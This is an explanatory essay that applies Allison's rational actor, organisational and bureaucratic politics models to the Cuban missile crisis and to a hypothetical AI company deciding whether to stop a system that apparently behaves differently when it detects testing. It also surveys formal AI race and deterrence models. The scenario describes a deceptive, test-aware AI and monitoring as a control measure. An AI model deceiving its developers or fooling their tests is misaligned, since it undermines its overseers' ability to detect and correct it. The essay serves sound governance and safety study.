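# Rational actor and bureaucratic politics models of decisions in an AI crisis

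## What are the three models, and what counts as an AI crisis decision?

The rational actor, organisational behaviour and governmental politics models are three ways of explaining why a government did what it did. In the rational actor model, the government acts like a single person choosing the best means to an end. In the organisational behaviour model, its actions result from the routines of its departments, and in the governmental politics model, they result from bargaining among officials who want different things. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, used all three in 1969 to explain the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The models can also be applied to companies, and to emergencies in which there is evidence that a powerful AI system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

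Suppose that researchers at an AI company report that its best system appears to be deceiving them, because it behaves differently when it has signs that it is being tested. Their evidence is a few dozen transcripts, most of which could also have an innocent explanation. The system writes much of the company's code, a rival is perhaps two months behind, and someone must decide whether to stop using the system. Any forecast of what happens next depends on whether the forecaster sees the decision as the choice of the company as a whole, acting in its own interest, the result of its standing procedure for such reports, or the outcome of a disagreement among a handful of executives and board members.

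### The decision and its options

An AI crisis decision is a choice that people make, under time pressure and uncertainty, about a powerful AI system that they suspect of misalignment. A company's routine release of a new model is not a crisis decision, because nobody suspects the model and the release can be delayed. A criminal's use of a well-behaved system doesn't count either, because the problem is the user. The definition includes uncertainty because it makes the choice hard. If the company stops the system over a false alarm, it loses its lead unnecessarily. If the alarm is real and the company keeps using the system, it may be relying on a deceptive system to do the work that would expose the deception.

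The people deciding usually have five options. They can continue as before while the researchers look for better evidence. They can stop using the system and fall back on an older, weaker one. They can keep using the system but restrict what it can reach, add monitoring, or keep it away from the most sensitive work, such as training its own successor. They can tell the government, and they can tell the public. Telling either can be combined with any other option, so a company might inform a ministry and change nothing else.

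Unlike the other options, continuing can happen without anyone choosing it. If the executives cannot agree, or if their meeting slips to the following week, the system keeps running, and an outside observer sees exactly what he would have seen if they had chosen to continue. Allison's three models are competing explanations of such observations.

### Allison's question

Allison developed the models in his doctoral thesis and published them as an article in the *American Political Science Review* in 1969 and as a book in 1971. The second edition, *Essence of Decision* (1999), which he wrote with Philip Zelikow, used archives opened since the Cold War and renamed Model II from "organizational process" to "organizational behavior". The historian Barton Bernstein (2000), in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, thought the revision left some of the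 first edition's conceptual problems unsolved.

In his 1969 article, Allison argued that most people who write on foreign policy use the rational actor model without realising it. When they see an act, they assume an actor with a purpose and try to identify that purpose. He wanted to supplement this habit, not abolish it. He illustrated the alternatives with a chess game projected on a screen, where the audience sees the moves but not who makes them. Most viewers would assume that one player was trying to win. After several games, a careful viewer might suspect that a loose alliance of organisations was playing, each moving its own pieces by a fixed procedure, or that several players with different aims shared control of the pieces. For example, a black rook's move might lose black a knight and gain the black side nothing, but make that rook the chief guardian of the palace.

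On 14 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy assembled about fifteen advisers, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council or "ExCom", and they argued in secret for most of a week. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade of military shipments to the island, which he called a "quarantine", a term with milder legal implications. Soviet cargo ships heading for the blockade line stopped on 24 October, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to dismantle the missiles. Kennedy put the chance of disaster at "between 1 out of 3 and even".

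Allison's book examines why the Soviet Union sent the missiles, why the United States responded with a blockade, and why the Soviet Union withdrew them. The article applies all three models only to the blockade, where the case for Models II and III is strongest.

### Model I: the rational actor

The unit of analysis is an action that a nation chooses. The analyst assumes that the nation has one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of what each option would bring, and that it takes the option whose consequences rank highest. To explain an action, the analyst works out what goals the nation must have had for that action to be its best option.

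Allison reported that the most cited explanation for why the Soviet Union sent missiles to Cuba came from Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, two specialists in Soviet strategy. They argued that the Soviet Union was well behind in long-range missiles and that shorter-range missiles in Cuba would partly close the gap. They reached this conclusion by elimination. If Soviet leaders had wanted only to defend Cuba, far fewer medium-range missiles would have been enough. They sent more than that, and added intermediate-range missiles, which were more expensive and easier to spot.

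Allison's Model I account of the blockade is also an elimination, this time among six options.

- Doing nothing would have let the Soviet Union double its capacity to strike the United States with missiles, and would have emptied a solemn presidential warning of meaning.
- Diplomatic pressure through the United Nations faced a Soviet veto, and the missiles would have become operational while the diplomats talked.
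- A secret approach to Fidel Castro was pointless because Soviet troops controlled the missiles.
- An invasion would have set American soldiers against some 20,000 Soviet ones.
- An air strike could not promise to destroy every missile and would have killed Russians, with a Soviet reply in Berlin or Turkey the likely result.
- A blockade was firm without being violent, left the next move to Khrushchev, and put any clash in the Caribbean, where the American navy was strongest.

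The same calculation, made in Moscow, explains the Soviet withdrawal. The United States was stronger around Cuba at every level of conflict short of nuclear war, and a nuclear war would have destroyed the Soviet Union, so retreat was the least bad option left.

### Model II: organisational behaviour

In this model, the unit of analysis is an output that an organisation produces by following its procedures. The analyst asks which organisations were involved, what routines they had, and what plans already existed. Leaders can choose among existing programmes and make small changes to them, but they can seldom get a new one created in a week. Allison's rule of thumb for prediction is that what an organisation does tomorrow will differ only marginally from what it does today.

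The model explains how the Soviet Union sent the missiles better than why it sent them. The Soviet Union had never built nuclear missile bases abroad, so it divided the job among established departments, which followed their usual procedures. Soviet forces did two things that a single rational planner who wanted surprise would not have done. Crews left the sites without camouflage until after American planes had found them, and troops whose presence was supposed to be secret decorated their barracks with Red Army stars visible from the air.

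The blockade illustrates the model throughout, beginning with its timing. Officials decided on 4 October to direct a flight over western Cuba, but the flight didn't succeed until ten days later. In the meantime, the State Department pressed for less risky methods, and the Air Force and the CIA quarrelled over whose pilots would fly. Kennedy speculated that if the missiles had been discovered on a different date, he might have made a less prudent choice.

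Organisations also shaped the options. Most of ExCom, including the president, at first preferred a "surgical" air strike on the missile sites alone. The Air Force started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba and proposed at least 500 sorties against missile sites, storage depots, airports and the artillery facing the American base at Guantánamo. American manuals classed the Soviet missiles as "mobile", so the planners wanted to bomb widely. A careful examination in the second week showed that moving a missile took six days. Planners then changed the label to "movable" and drew up a surgical strike, but the blockade was already in force. In Allison's account, the "mobile" label helped to remove the president's preferred option during the week in which he chose.

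Carrying out the blockade was also an organisation's job. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, went to the Navy's command centre to ask how its officers would handle the first interception. In the account Allison used, Admiral George Anderson waved the *Manual of Navy Regulations* at him and said everything was in there.

To explain the withdrawal, a Model II analyst can point out that the Soviet government had no prepared plan for decisive American action against the missiles. This is the weakest of the nine answers, because it explains why Moscow improvised but not why it retreated.

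### Model III: governmental politics

The unit of analysis is now a political outcome. The analyst asks who the players were, what each wanted, how much power each had, and how the issue reached them. Allison calls the regular path by which an issue comes to a decision an action channel, and it determines who takes part and when. The result is often what he calls a resultant, a term borrowed from mechanics, where forces pulling in different directions move a body in a direction that differs from all of them. Bargaining may likewise produce an outcome that no participant would have chosen.

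Allison added two more observations to the model. The first is that "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that an official's post often predicts his position on a question such as a budget, although personality and past commitments make the prediction less reliable. The second is that in a fast-moving game, officials who admit doubt lose to officials who are sure, so someone whose private judgement is 51 to 49 picks a side and fights for it. Listeners therefore hear more confidence than the evidence supports, which would matter a great deal in a meeting about ambiguous transcripts from an AI system.

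The bargaining account of the Soviet decision to send the missiles begins with Khrushchev's troubles at home. Washington had revealed how few long-range missiles he had, the economy was under strain, and his generals resented his cuts to the army. In this account, putting missiles in Cuba was a quick and cheap way to repair his standing. Allison conceded that he had too little evidence about Soviet politics to apply the model properly, and this answer was largely conjecture.

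Republicans in Congress had made Cuba an issue in the coming elections, so a purely diplomatic response would have badly hurt Kennedy politically, and he rejected such proposals from Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations. Air Force General Curtis LeMay and others wanted to bomb. Kennedy also distrusted the CIA's advice after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion the year before. Two of his closest advisers, his brother Robert and his counsel Theodore Sorensen, favoured a blockade. It was forceful enough to satisfy most of those who wanted force, and most of those who feared force could still accept it.

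On this model, the withdrawal came through a private deal between two leaders who each had colleagues to satisfy. Khrushchev needed a concession in return for his retreat, and the obvious one was the removal of the American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy could not agree to that publicly under pressure, but Allison guessed in 1971 that there had been a secret agreement, probably with Robert Kennedy as the go-between.

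### What the Soviet records changed

On the evening of 27 October, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles after the Soviet Union had dismantled its sites in Cuba. The condition was that Moscow kept the offer secret and did not put it in writing. Mark Kramer, who translated and annotated the Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union's *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962), notes that Robert Kennedy's own memoir glossed over the trade and that the president's other advisers did not acknowledge it for many years.

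The same protocol complicates the idea that the trade brought about the withdrawal. It consists of Vladimir Malin's notes on the 28 October meeting of the Presidium, the party's ruling committee. Near the top, Malin wrote that the Soviet side agreed to dismantle the missiles and that Khrushchev was dictating a letter to Kennedy. Dobrynin's report of his talk with Robert Kennedy appears further down, in a continuation of the session with a slightly different list of attendees. If Malin's notes follow the order of events, the Presidium had settled on withdrawal before it discussed the American offer. That favours the Model I answer, retreat under threat, over a bargain between the two leaders. However, the notes are terse and do not rule out that Khrushchev had heard the gist of the offer earlier.

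Allison also guessed that Khrushchev must have had a circle of advisers like ExCom, and the Presidium's records support him. They contradict a widely read summary of the book, which says that Soviet records proved Allison wrong and that Khrushchev spent the crisis effectively alone in his office. Khrushchev improvised no special committee because he already had a standing one, the Presidium. The Russian historian Alexander Fursenko (2006), in *Night Session of the Presidium of the Central Committee, 22–23 October 1962*, describes how Khrushchev had every member telephoned on the evening of 22 October and called to the Kremlin at once, before Kennedy had spoken. Malin's notes of that session, the Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union's *Presidium Protocol 60* (1962), list thirteen people present and nine speakers on the main item. For 27 October, the Central Committee's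 *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962) has twenty-two names, including the defence and foreign ministers, and for 28 October there are eighteen.

The presence of many officials at a meeting does not prove that they bargained. At several points Malin recorded unanimity, and on the last day Khrushchev simply dictated the letters. But on the first night a colleague seems to have influenced the decision. Khrushchev was outlining instructions that would have let Soviet forces in Cuba use tactical nuclear weapons against an airborne landing. Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, advised waiting until one in the morning, because otherwise the Americans might have grounds for using atomic weapons. The Presidium postponed the question until it had the text of Kennedy's speech.

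Historians have also had to reconsider why the Soviet Union sent missiles to Cuba. In Protocol 60 Khrushchev told his colleagues that "we wanted to intimidate and restrain the USA" over Cuba and did not want a war. Horelick and Rush had ruled out defence of the island as the motive because the deployment was larger than that goal required. Khrushchev spoke after the plan had gone wrong, when it was convenient to recall a defensive motive, so his remark does not settle the question. But it does show how Model I reasoning can go wrong. An analyst who infers the goal from the size of the deployment assumes that the planners matched the size to the goal, and a government that works through routines may not do so.

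According to Kramer's notes, four Soviet submarines near Cuba each had a torpedo that could carry a nuclear warhead, and American naval vessels forced three of them to surface. This makes the quarrel between McNamara and Anderson more alarming, because naval crews were carrying out that part of the crisis at sea, whatever ExCom had decided about its pace.

### Sorting the models by their assumptions

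Readers of Allison have often found it hard to say where Model II ends and Model III begins. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, traced the difficulty to assumptions that Allison had left unstated, and they built a typology from four questions:

1. Does one decision-maker act, or do many?
2. If there are many, do they share the same goals?
3. Are they perfectly rational, or do they have ordinary human limits on attention and calculation?
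4. Do they have complete information, meaning that they know what everyone has done so far and what outcome any set of moves will bring?

Bendor and Hammond point out that people with identical goals can still fail badly, because each sees a different part of the situation and somebody has to work out who should tell what to whom. Analysts who replace the single actor with many tend to overlook this and assume that the actors are in conflict.

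The answers to the first three questions give six cells, and each cell divides again according to whether information is complete.

| | Perfectly rational | Imperfectly rational |
|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker | Cell 1: Model I | Cell 2 |
| Many, same goals | Cell 3 | Cell 4: Model II at first sight |
| Many, conflicting goals | Cell 5: Model III at first sight | Cell 6: Models II and III on a closer reading |

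Model I belongs in cell 1. Allison mostly wrote as if its single actor had complete information, but Bendor and Hammond would move it to the incomplete-information half of the cell, because uncertainty about the other side's motives and abilities is central to international politics. Their argument applies even more strongly to a company that cannot tell whether its own AI system is deceiving it.

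Model II belongs in cell 6 because its actors have conflicting goals. Like cell 4, it has limited people following simple rules in an uncertain world, but Allison also gave his organisations parochial priorities, conflicts that they never quite resolve, and a desire for territory. He described them steering their superiors by offering one real option between two extremes. Model III also belongs in cell 6. Its players calculate shrewdly how to use their influence, as in cell 5, but they also misunderstand one another, overlook choices and raise issues too late, so they are not perfectly rational. The two models therefore share the same assumptions, although Model II came from organisation theory and Model III from the study of political bargaining.

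Because of this overlap, the same evidence can support both models. One can attribute the ten-day delay of the U-2 flight to the procedures for assigning missions, or to the fight between the CIA and the Air Force over who would control such flights in future. Allison and Morton Halperin merged the two models in 1972, and some later authors call the combination "bureaucratic politics". Bendor and Hammond thought the merger was probably a mistake, because nobody had yet made clear what either model assumed. The distinction matters in practice because it affects what would have to change to get a different result. If routines decided the matter, new people in the same posts would have produced much the same outcome, whereas if bargaining decided it, replacing one participant might have been enough to change the outcome.

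No published study appears to have applied all three models to a misalignment crisis, so applying them to the AI company is a reconstruction. Suppose that on Friday, three days after the researchers' report, the system is still running under somewhat closer monitoring. A cell 1 analyst concludes that the company weighed its lead against the danger and judged a partial measure best. A cell 4 analyst suspects that everyone wanted the safe course, but the people who understood the transcripts never reached the people who could shut the system off, and the company increased monitoring because it had a procedure for doing so. In cell 6, the safety team may have asked for a shutdown and the product team for no change, and their bargaining produced the closer monitoring. All three accounts can explain Friday's outcome, but they imply different responses when the researchers bring a second batch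 of transcripts on Monday. On the cell 1 account, stronger evidence should move the company towards stopping. On the cell 4 account, it helps only if it reaches someone with the authority to act, and on the cell 6 account, only if it changes the mind of someone whose support the product team needs.

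## What would a single rational decision-maker do?

To forecast a decision with Model I, an analyst has to state what the company weighed and how much each consideration counted. Saying only that the company weighed its lead against the danger explains little, because the same phrase would fit a decision to stop. Allison gave no formula for this, so the one below is a reconstruction. Like the rest of Model I, it leaves out any disagreement among the people making the decision.

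### The stopping calculation

The company should stop using the suspect system if

p·r·L > c + q·M

The left side is the expected loss that stopping would prevent, and the right side is the expected cost of stopping.

- p is the probability that the system is misaligned.
- r is the share of the danger that stopping removes. It is below 1 if the system may already have planted flaws in the company's code, or if a rival runs a similar system.
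- L is the loss from the catastrophe that a misaligned system would cause.
- c is the cost of the delay, such as lost sales and slower research.
- q is the added chance that a rival takes the lead because the company stopped.
- M is the loss to the company if the rival does so.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.2, r is 0.5, L is 100, c is 2 and M is 50. Stopping then prevents an expected loss of 10. If q is 0.1, stopping costs 2 + 5 = 7, and the company stops. If q is 0.2, stopping costs 2 + 10 = 12, and it continues. The transcripts are the same in both cases, and only the company's belief about a competitor differs. The decision switches when q is 0.16, and nobody can estimate such a probability to within a few percentage points.

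The company could also take a partial measure, such as keeping the system away from the most sensitive work. Suppose this removes 0.3 of the danger, costs 1 and adds 0.06 to the rival's chances. It then prevents an expected loss of 6 and causes one of 4, which leaves the company 2 better off than if it had changed nothing. A full stop would leave it 2 worse off if q is 0.2.

Waiting for better evidence can also be rational. Suppose, still with q at 0.2, that a week of tests would move p to either 0.4 or zero, with equal odds. If p is 0.4, stopping prevents a loss of 20 and costs 12, for a net gain of 8. The tests offer an even chance of that gain, so they are worth 4. The company should wait for them if another week of use adds less than 4 to the expected loss. However, tests that a deceptive system can fool are worth less.

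### When the rival is also deciding

So far q has been a fixed number, but in a real race the rival makes its own decision and may be watching the company's. Bendor and Hammond thought the lack of such interaction was a serious omission in Allison's Model I. Game theorists predict that the players will end up at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which each player does as well as it can given the other's choice, though both may dislike the result.

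Suppose that two companies each discover a suspect system, with the same numbers as before. Each system exposes both companies to an expected loss of 20 (p·L), and stopping it halves that loss. A company loses 2 by stopping its system. If only one company stops, it loses another 10 by falling behind, and its rival gains 10. The table gives the totals, with company A's first in each pair.

| | B stops | B continues |
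|---|---|---|
| A stops | −22, −22 | −42, −20 |
| A continues | −20, −42 | −40, −40 |

A is better off by 2 if it continues, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore continue and end at −40, although both would have preferred the −22 they could have had by stopping together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An observer who inferred the companies' wishes from the outcome would wrongly conclude that they didn't much mind the danger.

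This result depends on the gain of 10 for moving ahead. Without it, a company that continued alone would get −30, so it would rather stop if it expected its rival to stop. Stopping together is then an equilibrium, but so is continuing together, and each company's choice depends on whether it trusts the other to stop. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the international race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything, is a trust dilemma of this kind, assuming that states are rational and put survival first. A post on the LessWrong forum, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, also rejects the more familiar label.

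Bendor and Hammond's other example is chicken, in which each player can concede or be aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 8 and the other gets −3. If both concede, each gets 0, and if both are aggressive, each gets −10. There are two equilibria, each with one side conceding, and each player prefers the one in which the other concedes. Two AI companies would be playing chicken if it were so dangerous for both to continue that each would rather stop alone. Each would then have a reason to appear committed to continuing, but if neither gave way, they would get the outcome that both ranked last.

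If a company's rival credibly promises to stop, the effect depends on which game the two are in. In the trust dilemma, the promise is enough to make the company stop too. In the prisoner's dilemma, it changes nothing, because the company still does better by continuing. In chicken, it makes the company more likely to continue.

### Formal models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later authors treat as the foundation of this literature. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's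 success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level slightly becomes slightly more likely to win, but it runs more risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams, these effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(e·n), or at full safety if μ/(e·n) exceeds 1. For two teams with μ at 1 and enmity (e) at its maximum of 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. If the enmity between two teams falls by half, the chance of disaster drops to zero because beating the rival is no longer worth any added risk.

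The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they are. In the same two-team case, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds if each team knows its own capability, and it is also two thirds if both teams know both capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes risks if the runner-up is close.

Each team in this model has one safety level and one degree of enmity, so the model cannot represent a safety department that wants more caution than the board. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) combines even more people into each player. Two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking on most or all important tasks. The paper assumes that countries guide their companies' choices. That may be reasonable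 for a long competition, but it is a poor fit for the first days of a crisis, when a company may have evidence that its government has never seen.

Abraham and colleagues found that countries tend to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk exceeds the benefit, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026) similarly found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding a cumulative existential risk to a series of race games could create conditions for cooperation.

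*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for how harmful a catastrophe must be before a state should pause. The model allows a disaster to be far worse than losing to a bitter enemy, which was the worst it could be in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and they measure the harm from catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with moderate uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give thresholds of roughly 0.8 and 2.2. If the harm is below 0.8, both states race. Between the two thresholds, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause, as in the trust dilemma. Above 2.2, each pauses even if the other races. Halving the uncertainty raises the thresholds to about 1.6 and 8.9, because cutting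 corners then gives a surer advantage.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about the size of the catastrophe. In his model, a disaster ruins every player, whoever causes it. The loss therefore appears in the payoffs for both going first and waiting, and cancels out when a player compares them, so the disaster deters no one, however large it is. In the stopping calculation, this corresponds to an r of zero, which makes the left side zero for any value of L. Tan also concludes that "warning shots", meaning disasters that fall short of extinction, would not slow the race. He proposes changing the payoffs instead by making developers liable for unsafe deployment or by sharing the winner's prize.

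Tan attributes the disagreement to timing. Abraham and colleagues ask what countries would choose before a race starts, whereas in his model the race is under way and each player expects its rival to accelerate. His result also requires second place to be nearly worthless. A company with a suspect system therefore has to ask how much of the danger would remain if it stopped alone. If the danger lies mainly in its own system, r is well above zero and the size of the catastrophe matters a lot. Tan's argument applies if a rival is about to deploy something equally dangerous.

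In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without government intervention. Each firm can change its speed of development at any moment, while the safety threshold advances at a constant rate below the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's capabilities pass that threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and its likelihood rises or stays the same as the gap widens.

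For two firms level at the threshold, pacing together pays at least as well as racing together if the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of top speed, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. If racing raised profits by 10% a year and safety advanced at half of top speed, the hazard would have to be at least 5% a year. In the full game, racing is the equilibrium at low hazards and pacing at high ones. At intermediate hazards both are equilibria, so one pair of firms could race while an identical pair paced, because their expectations differed. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of disaster, and they note that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about harm to others.

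Fudenberg and Koh also found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities, which seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' warning about too much information. The results differ because teams in Armstrong's model choose a safety level once and can't react afterwards, so they can use information only to judge how close the competition is. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they see, so a firm has less reason to break away if its rival will notice quickly.

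*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces the pressure to race to impatience, the harm that one firm's speed does to others, and the contest for the prize. It also reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed, which agrees with Armstrong's comparison of two teams and five.

Most of these models concern how fast to develop AI, whereas the decision in an AI crisis is whether to keep using an existing system. The difference matters because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that pauses development while its capabilities are above the safety threshold remains exposed to disaster until safety catches up. A company that responded to the transcripts by postponing its next model, but let the suspect system keep writing code, would remain exposed in the same way.

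### Sabotage as a deterrent

States could also try to stop one another by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state races for superintelligence to dominate the others, its rivals are in danger whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so they have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin with espionage and covert tampering, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres and finally to physical attacks. A state that expects this has less to gain from racing.

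In the stopping calculation, the threat of sabotage increases the expected loss from continuing. With q at 0.2, the company continued because that was better than stopping by a margin of 2. If continuing also brought a 10% chance of sabotage, with a loss of 30, the left side would rise by 3 and the company would stop.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat each great power as a single calculating player. They say that deterrence requires dangerous AI to be "restricted to rational actors", meaning that AI chips must be kept away from rogue regimes and extremist factions. However, they also discuss individual officials, who might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who set the acceptable risk of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. The stopping calculation shows how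 officials could come to accept a double-digit risk. If they regard a rival's victory as no better than the catastrophe, M rises from 50 to 100. With q at 0.2, the expected loss from stopping is then 22, and they continue unless p exceeds 0.44.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum replied to the proposal. They accept that a working deterrence regime would prevent a race. But if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

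At first, only the company knows about the transcripts, so they can't deter or provoke rivals. If the company's government then announced that the country's best AI system appeared to be deceiving its makers, rivals might treat the announcement as grounds for an attack. Under MAIM, a rational government might therefore prefer to keep quiet, although secrecy would deprive it of outside help.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid and because nobody could verify compliance. Roussel and colleagues answer part of this objection with thresholds that show a pause can serve a state's interests, but they concede that a pause may still not be feasible if states cannot check on one another.

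### Does the model explain too much?

Allison complained that an imaginative analyst can construct a rational account of anything a government does. The same complaint applies to the stopping calculation. An outsider can see whether the company stopped but not its estimates of p, q or M, so he can adjust the six quantities to make either decision look rational. If the company stopped, he can infer that it thought the danger was high, and if it continued, that it feared its rival.

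The analyst can reduce this freedom by predicting how the decision will change. Suppose the company continues with p and q both at 0.2, and Monday's transcripts then raise p to 0.3. Stopping now prevents an expected loss of 15 and causes a loss of 12, so the company should stop. It should also stop if p stays at 0.2 but its rival announces a pause that brings q below 0.16. If p rises to 0.3, the rival announces its pause, and the system still keeps running, the analyst must either revise the company's goals after the fact or accept that it isn't behaving as one rational actor.

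Bendor and Hammond replied that Allison had tested a version of Model I so simple that nobody should have expected it to do well. Allison's rational analyst looked for a single goal that explained why the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba. But a rational actor can have several goals and trade them off, so the Soviet Union could have cared mainly about the balance of missiles and still have wanted to protect Cuba. A goal can influence a decision even when the chosen action isn't the best way to achieve it. By the same reasoning, a company that chooses closer monitoring over a shutdown may still care about safety.

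Allison's version also left out time. Suppose the company pays immediately for stopping, any catastrophe is three years away, and the company discounts future losses by a fifth each year. A loss of 100 then counts as about 51, and stopping prevents an expected loss of about 5 instead of 10. The company therefore continues even when q is 0.1 and stopping costs 7, although a more patient company with the same goals and evidence would stop.

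Bendor and Hammond also wanted the model to cover attitudes to risk. An experiment in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) illustrates why. In each round of a race between two companies, the players choose a safe step that advances them by 1 or an unsafe step that advances them by 1.5 but adds to the risk that the company loses everything at the end. The race lasts nine rounds on average. People played this game in more varied ways than leading AI language models, which tended towards extreme strategies. So an analyst who knows the payoffs still can't deduce what a particular player will do.

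Rational players may even have a reason to be unpredictable. In another of Bendor and Hammond's examples, the United States chooses how closely to inspect Cuba and the Soviet Union chooses whether to send missiles. The Soviet Union prefers to send them only if inspections are lax, and the United States prefers to inspect closely only if missiles are being sent. No fixed pair of choices is therefore stable, and each side does best by being unpredictable. A government deciding how often to inspect AI companies could face the same problem, so a surprising decision is not in itself evidence against Model I.

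These additions make the model more realistic, but they also make Allison's complaint harder to answer, because an analyst who can choose the company's goals, patience and attitude to risk can fit even more behaviour. The formal race models are better in this respect because they start from stated assumptions and derive results from them. Even so, Tan and Roussel's group disagree about whether a worse catastrophe would restrain a rational state. An analyst can therefore predict little from rationality alone, without specifying the payoffs, the timing and what each side can see. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that treating nations as rational actors is a simplification. For example, a governing party that wants to win the next election may choose a policy that is bad for the country in the long run.

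Some critics of AI companies keep the single actor but give it a different goal. In their view, a leading AI company acts to increase its own power and its ability to build stronger systems, whatever its safety staff want. The staff may be sincere, and the company will fund their research while it is cheap, but it will weaken or abandon any commitment that would seriously slow it down. This is Model I with a large M and a small L. It predicts that the company will keep using the suspect system under somewhat closer monitoring, as it did on Friday.

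Allison's complaint also applies to the critics' account, because they can describe almost any sacrifice for the sake of caution as good publicity. The account also leaves many decisions undetermined. Managers who want faster progress may resent a delayed release far more than the loss of 5% of their computing power, so a company can give its safety team a great deal without slowing down much. How much it gives may then depend on who asks and who has to agree. A fair test would have to specify in advance what sacrifice would count against the account, such as a two-month shutdown on ambiguous evidence by a company whose rival is two months behind.

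## What if the response comes from routines and existing plans?

Someone has to know all six quantities to do the stopping calculation. In a real company, the researchers know most about p, the finance department about c, and whoever follows the competition about q. Model II starts from this division of knowledge, so an analyst using it would read the company's procedures before speculating about its goals.

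### Bounded rationality and satisficing

Allison built Model II on the work of Herbert Simon, James March and Richard Cyert, known as the Carnegie School. Simon's starting point was bounded rationality, the idea that people try to choose sensibly but have limited attention, knowledge and powers of calculation. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947) he argued that an isolated person cannot come near full rationality, because there are too many alternatives to explore and too much to know about each. People instead decide what would be good enough, look at options one at a time, and take the first that qualifies, which Simon later called satisficing.

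In the stopping calculation, with p and q both at 0.2, the company did best by keeping the system away from sensitive work. Suppose that new transcripts raise p to 0.5. The restriction is now worth 15 − 4 = 11 and the full stop 25 − 12 = 13, so a maximising company would switch to the stop. A satisficing company that had already restricted the system would find the restriction still good enough and would not reconsider it.

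In *Organizations* (1958), March and Simon wrote that a person can attend to only one part of a problem at a time, whereas an organisation can assign each part to a different person. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Cyert and March added that a firm's departments have different goals and rarely reconcile them, and that a firm looks for remedies close to the symptom and to what it already does.

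The company with the suspect system might go through these steps as follows. On Tuesday a manager divides the problem among three teams. The researchers will collect more transcripts, the security team will check whether the system has reached anything it shouldn't, and the product team will find out whether customers have noticed. Security searches its logs, finds no intrusion and reports, correctly by its own standards, that there has been no incident. Each team then looks for a remedy among its existing tools. The researchers suggest another round of an existing test, security suggests an extra alert, and the product team suggests a filter. The alert seems adequate, and engineers can add it in an afternoon through the usual request form. On Friday the system is running under closer monitoring, and nobody has compared this option with shutting the system down.

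### Two tests from Cuba

Allison's best evidence about the uncamouflaged missile sites is the contrast between how the Soviets shipped the missiles and how they built the sites. Departments that specialised in secrecy oversaw the shipping to Cuba, which was done in great secrecy. Construction crews then built the sites as they did at home, without camouflage.

Later evidence supports part of this account. Anatoly Gribkov, a Soviet general who helped to plan the deployment, recalled in *Operation ANADYR* (1994) that a delegation had visited Cuba beforehand and reported that palm trees would hide the missiles. Gribkov thought the idea absurd. So the leaders did want concealment, but they had accepted bad advice about how easy it would be. A Model I actor with poor information could make the same mistake. Bendor and Hammond mention another possibility, that the Soviets had sound engineering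 reasons for laying out the sites in their usual pattern. The crews did camouflage the sites later, so an order could override their routine.

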